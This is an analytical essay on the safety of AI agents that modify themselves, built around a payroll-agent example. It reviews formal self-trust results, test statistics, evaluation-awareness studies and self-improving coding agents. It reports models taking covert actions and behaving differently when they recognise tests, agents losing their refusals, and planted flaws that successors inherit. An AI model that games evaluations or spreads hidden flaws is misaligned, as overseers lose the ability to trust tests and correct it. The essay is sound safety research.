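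Fallenstein and Soares identify this paradox and the Löbian obstacle as the two ways that naive designs fail in their model. Marcello's waterfall avoids the obstacle but falls into the paradox. Model polymorphism and a modified waterfall avoid both, so the workshop notes propose stricter tests, such as whether an agent can safely copy a decision from its double. A commenter objected to that test at first, because an agent told that it was about to take some action might conclude that the action was safe and take it. The commenter wanted every decision to rest on checks that a particular version had carried out. The author then limited the test to doubles that had worked out the decision for themselves.

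### Trust in degrees

Some of the trouble arises because these agents need certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The paper compares the probabilities to prices, so a ticket that pays £1 if a statement is true costs 70p when the algorithm gives the statement a probability of 70%. The algorithm is a logical inductor, which means that no trader with an efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited sum.

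Such an algorithm comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, conditional on giving a statement a probability of at least 95% after more computation, it already gives the statement about 95%. It also becomes nearly certain that no proof below a given length derives a contradiction from its theory, even when that length grows very fast as the algorithm runs. Neither result conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the algorithm never proves that everything it will come to believe is true.

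The guarantee holds only in the long run and sets no useful limit on how wrong the algorithm may be when it has to decide about a change. It applies only if the later beliefs come from the same algorithm with more computing time, so an agent cannot use it to decide whether to trust a successor with a rewritten reasoning procedure. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

Other work turns from beliefs to decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

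### Christiano's reply and MIRI's answer

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano argued that a practical agent needs no formal self-trust, just as people need none to rely on wise peers. If the agent learns that it gives a statement a probability of 49% and that the statement is true, it changes its mind and believes the statement. He thought the agent could treat a self-referring sentence such as "I give this sentence a probability below 50%" in the same way, so he did not consider Gödel's results especially troublesome for such an agent.

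MIRI's researchers might worry that a mistake in the first agent's standards of reasoning would last forever. If its designers left out a valid pattern of reasoning, the agent would reject it and build successors that did the same. Christiano doubted this, because an agent that wants accurate predictions will tend to adopt whatever reasoning produces them. In his view, a formal technique for approving successors is promising only if it improves the agent's predictions.

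He also thought that people had overestimated the number of dangerous steps. He expected about ten batches of improvements to make the original design obsolete, so he put the number of changes in the tens at most, not the billions. If he was right, even the simple descent from T₅₀ to T₀ might be long enough. An agent that relied on ordinary evidence would still need a very low error rate, but not the almost unattainable one that a billion changes would require.

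*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* accepts that an agent that reasoned perfectly under uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. But nobody knows how to build such an agent, and the agenda calls for special care because everything that follows depends on the first agent's judgement. It compares a military drone with an AI general running a whole war. Existing methods can verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general can devise strategies nobody expected. Engineers often use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. An agent might need something similar for its riskiest self-modifications, even if it reasoned informally about everything else.

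Switching to probabilities does not remove every paradox either. The agenda reports that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics, and according to the workshop notes, Christiano's system for reasoning about its probabilities runs into a version of the procrastination paradox. The later method of logical induction overcomes some of these problems.

Christiano's argument is persuasive against the claim that Löb's theorem makes premise 2 impossible, since people trust calculators, colleagues and their own notes without formal proof that they are sound. But the payroll agent would then have to learn how far to trust a successor from experience rather than from proof, and most of that experience would come from small changes.

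### A candidate that consults the gate

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about a successor. Moser and colleagues ask whether any automatic gate, by proof or by other means, could accept every improvement and nothing else. They treat an agent as a program and require the gate to accept or reject every candidate in finite time. A gate is reliable if it accepts only changes that improve the agent, and non-conservative if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate can be both for all possible programs.

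Their scoring rule is very simple. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The current agent outputs 0, so it scores 0. Someone now proposes a successor that contains a copy of the gate's code and does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace the current agent with itself.
2. If the gate's verdict is "accept", it outputs 0.
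3. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

For the payroll agent, the candidate might be a planner that works well only if the gate would reject it. Accepting this candidate would bring no improvement, and rejecting it would mean losing a real one. A result in the logician Stephen Kleene's 1950s textbook guarantees that such a program exists, because it shows how a program can use its own complete text in a calculation.

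The argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part nearly restates Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. Their proof adds a specific candidate that defeats a given gate, and they checked the main theorems in Lean.

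Weakening the requirement on the gate does not help. Suppose the gate only has to pick an improvement from a list when the list contains one, and can read the program that generates the list. An adversary can put a self-referring candidate first and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current agent. The candidate works only if the gate does not pick it, so the gate either picks a failure or misses the only improvement on the list.

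Three other variations fail as well:

- **A gate that tosses coins.** Suppose it is right at least two times in three on every candidate. Another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict, which would give a perfect gate without chance, and the theorem rules that out.
- **A secret gate.** An agent that cannot read the gate's code cannot build the troublesome candidate directly, but the candidate still exists. The agent may also learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts.
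- **A gate that remembers earlier proposals.** For any state of its memory, some candidate defeats it.

The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always returns a computable verdict. It therefore places no limit on how well people can judge, but it does not show that they would judge correctly.

### Which restrictions restore a guarantee

One option is to give up one of the two requirements. A gate that accepts only changes with valid proofs of improvement is still reliable. Reliability matters most for safety, so the theorem is less damaging to starting with small changes than it first appears.

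The other option is to limit what the gate has to evaluate. Moser and colleagues cap the running time of each candidate, the number of candidates, and the time spent generating each one. The gate runs every candidate up to the time limit and picks one that scores higher than the current agent if any does, so it never picks one that scores lower.

The limits also make the self-referring candidate fail. Suppose the gate runs 20 candidates for up to a minute each. A candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself cannot finish within its one-minute limit, so it scores zero.

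But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise this score while the real score falls. For example, a first version might solve all 100 of its tasks but take two minutes on each, so it scores 0 on a test with a one-minute limit. The next version solves one task quickly, can no longer solve another, and is still slow on the other 98. After 50 such changes, the test score has risen from 0 to 50 and the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 100 to 50, although nobody has tried to trick the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example.

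### Whether small changes qualify

Even a small edit can violate these restrictions. The self-referring candidate, for example, could be a few lines of code that call the gate and act on its verdict. Whether an edit meets the restrictions depends on whether the changed part can get information about the gate, how long it can run, and whether everything the developers care about falls within the limits.

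The calculator can meet all three conditions if its developers deny it access to the gate, stop it after one second, and require correct answers for numbers of up to eight digits. The bounded score then measures exactly what they want to know, apart from any faults in the surrounding system. Since nobody can try every eight-digit multiplication, the agent would either prove the answers correct or test a sample and accept some risk.

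The developers want a guarantee that the proof checker will never accept an invalid proof, however long. No finite set of tests can establish this, but a proof of the checker's correctness can, as Milawa's did. The gate would stay reliable, though it might reject some good checkers for lack of a proof.

Even a one-sentence memory can fail the conditions, because the agent may retrieve it in any later task. The planner only partly meets the conditions, because the quality of its plans depends on events at the company months later. A time-limited test would miss the most important consequences.

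Replacing the gate is harder still, because a new gate's value depends on every change it will accept or reject. The old gate could require a proof that the new one accepts only changes the old one would also have accepted. This proof would not need to show that the old gate is sound, and the new gate could be faster, as Milawa's later levels are. But the new gate could never accept a good change that the old one would have rejected.

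## What successful tests of small changes show about larger ones

Suppose the payroll agent has added 40 tools without causing harm, and its next change would be to rewrite its planner, but it cannot prove that the new planner will reason soundly. Under Premise 3, the agent's record with tools is evidence about the planner. The strength of that evidence depends on whether tests would reveal a faulty planner and on how closely the tests resemble the planner's later work.

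### The 2018 exchange about testing a copy

In July 2018 a post on an AI safety forum argued that an AI that repeatedly improves itself is very unlikely to stay safe without "zero-shot reasoning", the ability to get new and complex reasoning right at the first attempt and to have good grounds for confidence in it. People usually get a new thing right after a few rounds of trial and error, and they need more rounds the less it resembles what they have done before. The author wanted a guarantee at every step when an AI builds a far more powerful successor, which then builds another.

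The author did not think extreme caution could replace that guarantee. However long reviewers study a plan, they can be only as confident in it as they are that their blind spots hide no fault. A leading mathematics journal once accepted proofs of both a result and its opposite. Formal proof avoids this weakness in mathematics and software, and the author hoped researchers could extend something like it to plans in the outside world.

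The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) disagreed with the post in *Alignment Newsletter #13*. He thought its argument assumed an AI that maximises an explicit utility function, so that a faulty change could easily point the AI at a different goal. He did not expect powerful AI systems to work that way. He thought that making one component worse would probably make the system less effective without drastically changing what it was trying to do. An AI could therefore make a change without a formal proof, evaluate the result and undo the change if performance had dropped. He conceded that this would fail if the change drastically altered the AI's behaviour.

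His example was OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that learned the computer game Dota by playing against themselves. A version with a serious bug still learned to beat human players. In the comments on the post, he described a bug that penalised the networks for reaching level 25, though higher levels make a character stronger. He expected the developers to notice that such bugs slowed learning, and probably to fix them.

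The example also supports the other side, because developers have little reason to look for a mistake in the reward of a team that keeps winning. Shah himself called the bug "Not encouraging for safety" when he reported it elsewhere in the same newsletter.

Another commenter worried about pairs of bugs that cancel out, because an agent might fix only one of them. For example, one payroll tool might store deductions with the wrong sign while another adds them instead of subtracting them. Pay is correct until the agent fixes one tool, and then every deduction increases pay. Shah replied that the agent would notice this immediately and either restore the first bug or find the second. He was probably right about faults of this kind, since the error would appear on every payslip with a deduction.

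The commenter then asked whether the same approach would work for a change to how an AI evaluates its own modifications. Shah agreed that this called for extra care, but he thought an AI could take that care quite easily by making a modified copy of itself and running the copy on problems where it expected the change to help or do harm. He expected an AI with general reasoning ability to see for itself that a change might damage its ability to fix later mistakes, and to try the change in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) first.

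The commenter doubted that the AI would see this in time, and described two ways it could go wrong:

- **It may misjudge which of its future behaviour a change affects.** Suppose the payroll agent makes its planner give less weight to employees' complaints, so that it can finish the monthly run sooner. It expects to reverse the change if the complaints show that pay has become less accurate. But its successor gives complaints less weight, including complaints about this change, so it sees no reason to reverse anything.
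- **It may approve each change for a good reason and still follow a reckless policy.** Each change might bring a large benefit and carry a small risk of disabling the agent's backups. Accepting one such change could be reasonable, while accepting every change on those terms would probably lead to disaster.

The post's author agreed with the second point and felt uneasy about an AI that simply judged a complex self-modification to be fine. But the author's main concern was "daemons", parts of an AI that acquire goals of their own, do their assigned work well to gain influence, and later turn against the rest of the system. Since a daemon would improve performance at first, a performance test would favour it.

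Shah thought this worry was reasonable but did not think formal reasoning would remove it. He pointed to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It has strong mathematical guarantees, yet researchers still expect daemons to arise in it. He thought the problem needed separate research. The author partly agreed, but still thought formal reasoning might be essential against daemons that arise from interactions among an AI's many parts.

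### What the two sides disagreed about

Neither side thought testing was useless. The post's author would have been fairly comfortable with an AI improving itself without formal reasoning if it reliably accepted correction and never contained daemons. Shah wanted an AI to be very careful when it modified itself.

They disagreed about what a harmful change would look like afterwards. Testing and reverting works if the harm appears as poor performance and the reviewer still recognises it as harm. A faulty change to the calculator meets both conditions, because the sums come out wrong and the agent's standard for a correct sum stays the same. The change to how the planner treats complaints may meet neither, because the monthly run becomes faster and the successor no longer treats the mistakes as a problem.

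Shah agreed with the commenter that they had a second disagreement. The commenter thought that reasoning correctly about self-modification may require a complicated theory, and that an AI may become able to modify itself before it realises it needs one. Shah thought this portrayed the AI as much less sensible than a person. He thought he could make a better human with high confidence if he had a tool for modifying people that he understood reasonably well and could test it before committing himself.

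The commenter would probably use a dial that set their intelligence, but not a set of rules for moving cells around their body, because they could not foresee what moving the cells would do. Turning the dial beyond the normal range would still be risky, since some genes that raise intelligence may also raise the risk of brain cancer. Success with small turns would not show where such a side effect began.

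Shah's view supports starting small less than it first appears to. He was pessimistic about any system in which researchers set the procedure for self-modification, because he expected the procedure to be either too lax to stop harmful changes or too strict to let the AI change at all. He was confident instead in an AI that could reason generally and understood how its parts fitted together. The payroll agent isn't guaranteed to start with either ability, and its gate is the kind of procedure he distrusted. Its developers would have to measure how well the gate works.

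### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the developers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%. A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce this result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

In general, *n* clean trials give a limit of about 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If one trial fails, the developers need about 470 trials in total for the same limit of 1%. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean trials, which would take 34 years at one an hour.

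In a test of the calculator, each sum is a trial. For premise 3, each trial is a whole change, because the agent wants to know how often the changes that its gate accepts turn out to be harmful. Imagine that it has made 300 changes, nearly all of them new tools, and that none has done any harm:

| Kind of change | Changes made without harm | Highest rate of harm consistent with the record (95% confidence) |
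|---|---|---|
| New tool | 290 | 1.0% |
| Stored memory | 9 | 28% |
| Planner rewrite | 1 | 95% |
| Gate rewrite | 0 | No limit |

Together, the 300 changes give a limit of 1%, but only for a future change drawn from the same mixture. If the agent applies that figure to its next planner, it assumes that planner rewrites are no more likely to be harmful than new tools. This assumption is what must be shown to support premise 3, so the pooled figure cannot be evidence for it.

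The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 trials of a payroll tool consist of ten payslips, each tested in 30 versions that differ only in the employee's name. If the tool always handles every version of a payslip the same way, the developers have in effect run only ten trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%.

A trial counts as clean only if someone would have noticed any harm. If half of all harmful changes do damage that nobody discovers during the trial, a 1% limit on visible harm allows about 2% in total. For a tool that leaks data quietly, the hidden share could be much greater than half.

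### When the limit carries over to new work

A limit on the failure rate from one set of trials can sometimes be extended to different work. Suppose tests show that the calculator's failure rate is at most 1%, and a new planner then starts to give it different sums. If no kind of sum is more than *k* times as common in the new work as it was in the tests, the failure rate in the new work is at most *k* times 1%. This is because each kind of sum adds to the overall failure rate its share of the work multiplied by the calculator's failure rate on that kind, and this amount can grow by a factor of at most *k*.

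For example, sums that end in half a penny might make up 2% of the tests and 10% of the new planner's work. If no other kind's share has grown more than fivefold, the failure rate is at most 5%. But suppose the company opens an office in Japan and the tests included no payments in yen. No value of *k* covers a kind of sum that never appeared in the tests, so the tests set no limit on how often the calculator fails on yen payments.

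The rule also requires that the tested part stay the same. The calculator does, which is a good reason to prefer tools that the agent can add once and leave alone. A rewritten planner may decide differently even on jobs the old planner handled correctly, so the old planner's record gives no upper bound on how often the new one will fail. The developers can replay past jobs as fresh tests of the new planner, but they have to start the count of tests from zero.

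A planner that searches further can turn a rare fault into a common one. Shah's newsletter summarises a similar argument by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, that strong optimisation picks out extreme cases. If someone draws a million numbers from a bell curve and keeps only the largest, that number will almost certainly be at least four standard deviations above the average, though a single draw is that high only about once in 30,000 times.

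Suppose a fault in the calculator makes one plan in 10,000 look far cheaper than it is. A test of 300 randomly chosen plans has a 97% chance of missing the fault. The old planner compares 1,000 plans for each job and has about a 10% chance of coming across an affected plan. The new planner compares 100,000, so it almost certainly finds several. Because it picks the plan that looks cheapest, it will probably choose one of them, even though the calculator is as reliable as before.

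Shah accepted that Garrabrant's argument applies to an AI vastly smarter than people. He added that people often compete hard and still keep each other in check fairly well, without a deep understanding of how people work. He suggested this might continue step by step as AI systems became more powerful, though he said he was confused about the question overall. His suggestion resembles the hope behind starting small, but it concerns checks between agents of similar ability, and tests of calculators provide no evidence about such checks.

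Riskier changes also need a lower failure rate, because each failure costs more. At a 1% failure rate, a change that can misplace only a £20 expense claim costs the company 20p on average, while one that can send a £2 million payroll to the wrong account costs £20,000. The company would want far more evidence before allowing the second change, but it will usually have far less, since agents add tools more often than they replace planners.

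Some effects also take too long to appear in a test. A planner might handle every monthly run correctly and then make a mistake in the annual tax return. Observing 300 real returns would take the company 300 years. It can simulate them instead, but then it needs reason to think that the simulated years resemble real ones.

### Successors that recognise a test

When the successor contains a language model, a simulation can also fail because the model may recognise it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters even if the model intends no deception, as long as it behaves differently when the details of a task suggest a test, as they might if the payroll has 12 employees named "Test User" and the bank confirms every payment instantly.

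In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training meant to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on tests. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of test scenarios. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it had recognised a test of its alignment, and the researchers found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

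Anthropic reported a related result in the same month for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and in some scenarios the model then misbehaved more often. Both results come from 2025 models in scenarios designed to prompt misbehaviour, so neither shows how often models misbehave in ordinary work. But they show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks someone is testing it.

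A clean test record can be nearly worthless if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose a new version of the payroll agent misbehaves in 5% of the jobs it treats as real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. It then misbehaves in 0.5% of tests and has a 22% chance of completing 300 of them without a failure. If it could not recognise tests, that chance would be about one in five million. If it recognised every test, it would have a clean record however many tests the developers ran.

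A simple calculator cannot detect whether a sum comes from a test or from the payroll, so hundreds of successful trials with calculators are no evidence of whether a successor behaves well only during tests. That problem first arises when the agent changes its language model or the prompts and memories that guide the model, and by then the agent may already rely on its tests.

The developers can make the difference harder to detect by giving the successor the same real payroll jobs as the old version and holding back its payments until they have compared the two sets of results. This removes many of the clues in an artificial test, but the successor may still discover that the bank never receives its payments. The comparison also cannot include anything that depends on how the bank or the employees would have responded.

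### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Experiments with agents that edit themselves provide more direct evidence about long series of changes, though mainly about capability. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests because they thought most changes to an AI agent could not, in practice, be proved beneficial. Even a new testing tool might not help a coding agent, because a tool designed for one kind of project could confuse the agent on another.

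Their system starts with one simple coding agent. It has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It selects a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many working children are less likely to. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.
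2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the resulting child on coding tasks. It begins with ten tasks and generally runs more for agents that seem strong.
4. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. A low score does not exclude it.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in existing Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools, better handling of long inputs and a step in which the agent reviewed its own proposed solutions. The language models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparisons between versions of the system matter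 more than the scores.

Two comparisons bear on premise 3. In the first, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote all the modifications. The full system did better, which suggests that agents that had become better at coding tasks had also become better at improving coding agents. Zhang and colleagues had assumed this when they chose coding benchmarks as their test. However, the two kinds of work are very similar, since changing the agent is itself a coding task.

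In the second comparison, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest version, and it again did worse than the full system. Some changes that brought little immediate benefit became the basis for better agents many rounds later. If a payroll agent follows a single line of versions and accepts only those that score higher than the last, its gate would reject such changes and the agent might get stuck. An archive solves this problem, but it requires keeping and building on versions that tested worse.

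In any experiment of this kind, picking the agent with the best score overstates its ability, because the top score is partly luck. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 45% and took a test of 200 tasks, the luckiest would score about 53%. This effect is too small to account for a rise from 20% to 50%, and Zhang and colleagues found that the new features also helped with other language models and other benchmarks. They noted that the models' training data probably included SWE-bench problems but was less likely to include Polyglot problems.

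The series of changes was long but did not include the most dangerous kinds. The agents could edit their tools, prompts and working loop, but their language models stayed fixed, and they could not alter the archive, the selection of parents or the tests. Applied to the payroll agent, the experiment supports a long run of changes to tools and scaffold code while the gate stays the same. It provides no evidence about the fifth change on the list, in which the agent rewrites the gate.

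### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high scores, partly because its designers expected them to be good at producing further improvements. But in 2025, researchers who built a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own benchmark score was often a poor guide to how well its descendants would do.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his use of the term "clade", which means an ancestor and all its descendants. The system judges an agent by the combined test results of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and its three descendants solve 48%, 45% and 41%. Agent B solves only 42%, but its descendants solve 47%, 52% and 56%. A system that ranks agents only by their own scores would favor modifying A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would put more effort into B's branch.

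On SWE-bench and Polyglot, this method produced better coding agents than earlier self-improvement methods, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, and used less computing time. The improved agents also did well with other language models and on other coding tasks. The result is good evidence that records of descendants contain useful information missing from a single test score.

For premise 3, it also shows a limit on what an agent can learn before it accepts a change. A test of the successor measures what the successor can do now, but its value as a source of later versions becomes clear only after some of those versions have been tested. An experimenter with a sandbox can develop several branches and abandon the poor ones. The payroll agent could do the same with copies, but it cannot take back real payments that a successor has already made.

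### What the benchmark scores leave out

Both systems choose agents by the number of coding tasks they solve. These scores do not measure whether a descendant still refuses harmful requests, keeps passwords private or accepts correction from its developers. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes under human oversight and kept a traceable record of the modifications. These precautions limited the damage a bad agent could do but did not measure whether later agents were more or less likely to attempt harm.

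An agent that codes well is not necessarily safe. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, an agent's refusals of harmful requests fell sharply while its coding workflow was being automatically optimised for good code. An agent may also raise its score by exploiting the test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine revealed a mismatch between coding scores and later coding scores. If a coding score is an unreliable guide to later scores, it is probably a worse guide to later conduct that nobody has measured.

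Researchers could test premise 3 more directly by planting known harmful faults in changes of increasing size. Before each increase, they would use the earlier results to predict what share of the faulty changes the gate would accept. Suppose it accepted 1% of faulty changes of 100 lines, 2% at 200 lines and 4% at 400 lines. If they predicted 8% for 800 lines and then measured about 8%, they would have some reason to trust the next prediction. They would need to repeat the test for memories, search routines and planners, because the number of lines is a poor measure of risk. They could also plant only faults they had thought of, so the gate might accept a larger share of the faults that a more capable successor introduced by itself.

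## How errors build up over a series of changes

A gate that rarely accepts a harmful change can still let harm through if the agent makes enough changes. Suppose that each accepted change has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and that these chances are independent. The probability that ten accepted changes are all harmless is about 99%. For 1,000 changes, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that probability to 95%, the developers would have to cut the chance of harm to about 1 in 19,500 per change.

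Premise 4 is that errors the checks miss do not build up. This simple calculation counts against that premise, but it assumes that every change is equally risky, that errors are unrelated and that nobody repairs them.

### Unequal and related errors

The 2018 post about getting new reasoning right at the first attempt gives an example of unequal risks. A plan has 20 parts, and its makers believe that each has a 99.9% chance of working, so they expect the whole plan to succeed about 98% of the time. But they have overlooked problems in three parts, each of which has only an 80% chance of working. The plan's true chance of success is 0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³, or about 50%. With 100 parts and the same proportion of weak ones, it would be about 3%.

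A self-modifying agent could make the same mistake by applying the error rate of its easy changes to its hard ones. Suppose 990 of the payroll agent's 1,000 changes add tools, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and the other ten introduce new planners, each with a 10% chance. The probability that all 1,000 changes are harmless is about 13%. Checking the tools perfectly would raise this only to 35%, so the developers should work on the planners first.

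Related errors can make a completely clean series more likely. Suppose all 1,000 changes depend on one code tester, which has a 0.1% chance of being faulty. Every change is harmful if the tester is faulty and harmless otherwise. Each change still has a 0.1% chance of harm, but the whole series has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. This supports Christiano's point that splitting a change into many parts need not make failure likely. The average number of harmful changes is still one, however, because a faulty tester makes all 1,000 harmful.

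### When the agent can repair its faults

Repair can stop ordinary faults from accumulating. Suppose the agent has 1,000 parts. In each round of maintenance, a sound part has a probability *e* of becoming faulty, and a faulty part has a probability *r* of being repaired. If *f* is the faulty share, new faults appear at the rate *e*(1 − *f*) and repairs remove them at the rate *rf*. The two rates balance when

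*f* = *e*/(*e* + *r*).

With *e* at 0.1%, the faulty share settles at about 1% if *r* is 10% and about 9% if *r* is 1%. Without repair, 63% of the parts would be faulty after 1,000 rounds.

This result supports a weaker version of premise 4, in which errors stay few but never disappear. If 1% of the parts are faulty, that is still about ten faulty parts at any time. Repairing a part also does not undo what it did while faulty, such as paying a stranger.

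Some faults disable repair itself. For example, a change might delete the logs that reveal mistakes, or make the agent ignore its developers' corrections. If the chance of such a fault is only 0.01% per round and nobody outside the agent steps in, the chance that repair has stopped is about 10% after 1,000 rounds and 63% after 10,000. Once repair stops, ordinary faults build up again, and the faulty share rises from 1% to about half in 700 rounds. A higher repair rate for ordinary faults does not help, because the agent can no longer make any repairs. Developers need to either use a repair process that the agent cannot change or keep reducing the chance of disabling it as the series goes on.

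### Whether a corrigible agent corrects its own drift

A corrigible agent lets its developers correct it. Some researchers hope that such an agent would keep itself corrigible. It would want its developers to be able to correct it, so it would look for flaws in its own corrigibility and help fix them. It would not have to be perfectly corrigible at the start, because an agent that was close enough would become more corrigible over time.

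A toy model shows when this could work. Let *x* be the agent's drift, from 0% for a fully corrigible agent to 100% for one that resists all correction. Each change adds 4 percentage points of drift. The agent then removes drift equal to 0.2 × *x* × (1 − *x*), where the factor (1 − *x*) reflects that a less corrigible agent tries less hard to remove it.

| Current drift | Added by a change (points) | Removed by the agent (points) | Result |
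|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.8 | Drift grows |
| 30% | 4 | 4.2 | Drift shrinks |
| 60% | 4 | 4.8 | Drift shrinks |
| 80% | 4 | 3.2 | Drift grows |

An agent that starts below about 72% settles near 28%, while one that starts above 72% keeps getting worse. If each change added only 1 point, the agent would settle near 5% and could recover from anything below about 95%. If each change added 6 points, the agent would never settle, because it can remove at most 5 at once. In this model, self-correction works better when each change causes little drift, so small changes are better if they cause less drift than large ones.

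The model rests on the assumption that the agent can detect its drift. The 2018 post accepts that corrigibility might be robust and simple enough to learn, but considers it unlikely that this would be true along with the other conditions for safety, such as an easy way to prevent daemons (parts of an AI with goals of their own). A small bug might also create a security flaw that nobody notices until a daemon suddenly exploits it.

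Another criticism is about how developers would choose the first agent. In one plan, they try different ways of training an AI whose written reasoning they can read, and keep the method that produces the most corrigible-looking reasoning. The resulting AI then oversees a more capable successor whose reasoning people cannot follow. Supporters point out that each AI is transparent to the one before it, and that the first is transparent to people. The critic replies that the developers selected the first AI for looking corrigible, and an AI can look corrigible without being corrigible.

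Suppose 10% of the training methods produce a corrigible AI, which always looks corrigible. Of the other 90%, three in ten produce an AI that looks corrigible but is not. An AI that looks corrigible then has only a 27% chance of being corrigible. If it is not, it may leave its own flaw alone while fixing others, and the developers may take those repairs as a sign that the process works.

### Measured decline in agents that modify themselves

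Some experiments have found that safety kept declining over many changes. Shao and colleagues found that stored lessons nearly halved their coding agent's refusals and raised the share of harmful requests for which it produced working code from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent still failed to complete many of the harmful tasks it no longer refused, but a more capable agent might complete more of them.

Every tested model that trained on data it had generated itself became less safe. After training on tasks it chose itself, a computer-use agent stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites, which it had previously avoided.

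The gradual fall in safety over 200 steps of self-training suggests that many small changes pushed in the same direction. These declines do not fit a pattern of rare, independent accidents. A gate that compares each version only with the one before may miss such a gradual decline. Suppose an agent starts with a safe-response rate of 60% and loses 0.1 percentage points at each step. To detect one step's loss reliably, the developers would need about 3 million test prompts for each version. After 200 steps, the rate would be 40%, and about 75 prompts per version would usually be enough to detect the difference from the original.

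Successors can also inherit a fault that someone planted, as Ken Thompson explained in 1984 using the example of tampered compilers. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested a similar risk in three self-modifying coding agents. They gave the agents manipulated benchmark tasks that could be solved only by skipping a security check, then gave later versions ordinary tasks that needed the check.

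In Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the later versions left out the check in all 30 of their solutions in every manipulated run, while versions from runs with clean tasks never left it out. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to affect, partly because its instructions told it to propose only general improvements. The attack worked on it only after Roesner and Kohno changed those instructions, and then with only one of the three language models they tried. They ran each system only a few times, so the results show that inheritance can happen but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

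They also tested whether further self-modification would remove the flaw. They took one affected version of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine and let it evolve for nine more generations:

| Tasks used in the further generations | Solutions with the flaw |
|---|---|
| The manipulated tasks | 29 of 30 |
| Clean versions of the same tasks | 28 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark, with one task added for this flaw | 27 of 30 |
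| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 of 30 |

The flaw did not lower the agent's score on the clean tasks, so the agent had no reason to remove it. Adding one task that targeted the flaw to the security benchmark made little difference. In the repair formula, *r* stayed close to zero except with the tasks designed to penalise this flaw, and developers can write such tasks only if they know what to look for.

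Review did not reliably help either. Three model reviewers check the Self-Improving Coding Agent's changes, and they let the harmful instructions through. In one run, the agent flagged the instruction as bad security practice and proposed a safer version, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the instruction stayed.

### Risk budgets

If repair is unreliable, the gate can be designed to limit the chance that it ever accepts a harmful change. A risk budget caps that chance for the whole series and divides the allowed risk among the changes. If the series has no set end, the shares must shrink, because equal shares would eventually add up to more than the cap.

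One rule for a 5% budget gives change *n* the share

δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²*n*²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly 5%. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are related.

Suppose the payroll company counts a change as harmful if the successor fails at least 1% of its jobs. As with the limits from clean trials, the number of tests *N* must be large enough that 0.99ᴺ is no greater than δₙ:

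| Change | Share of the risk | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 348 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 806 |
| 100th | 1 in 329,000 | 1,265 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 33 million | 1,723 |

The number of tests per change grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the change's share. Each time the number of changes grows tenfold, the next change needs about 458 more tests. The first 100 changes need about 107,000 tests in total. If the developers knew that there would be exactly 100 changes, they could give each an equal share and would need only about 76,000 tests.

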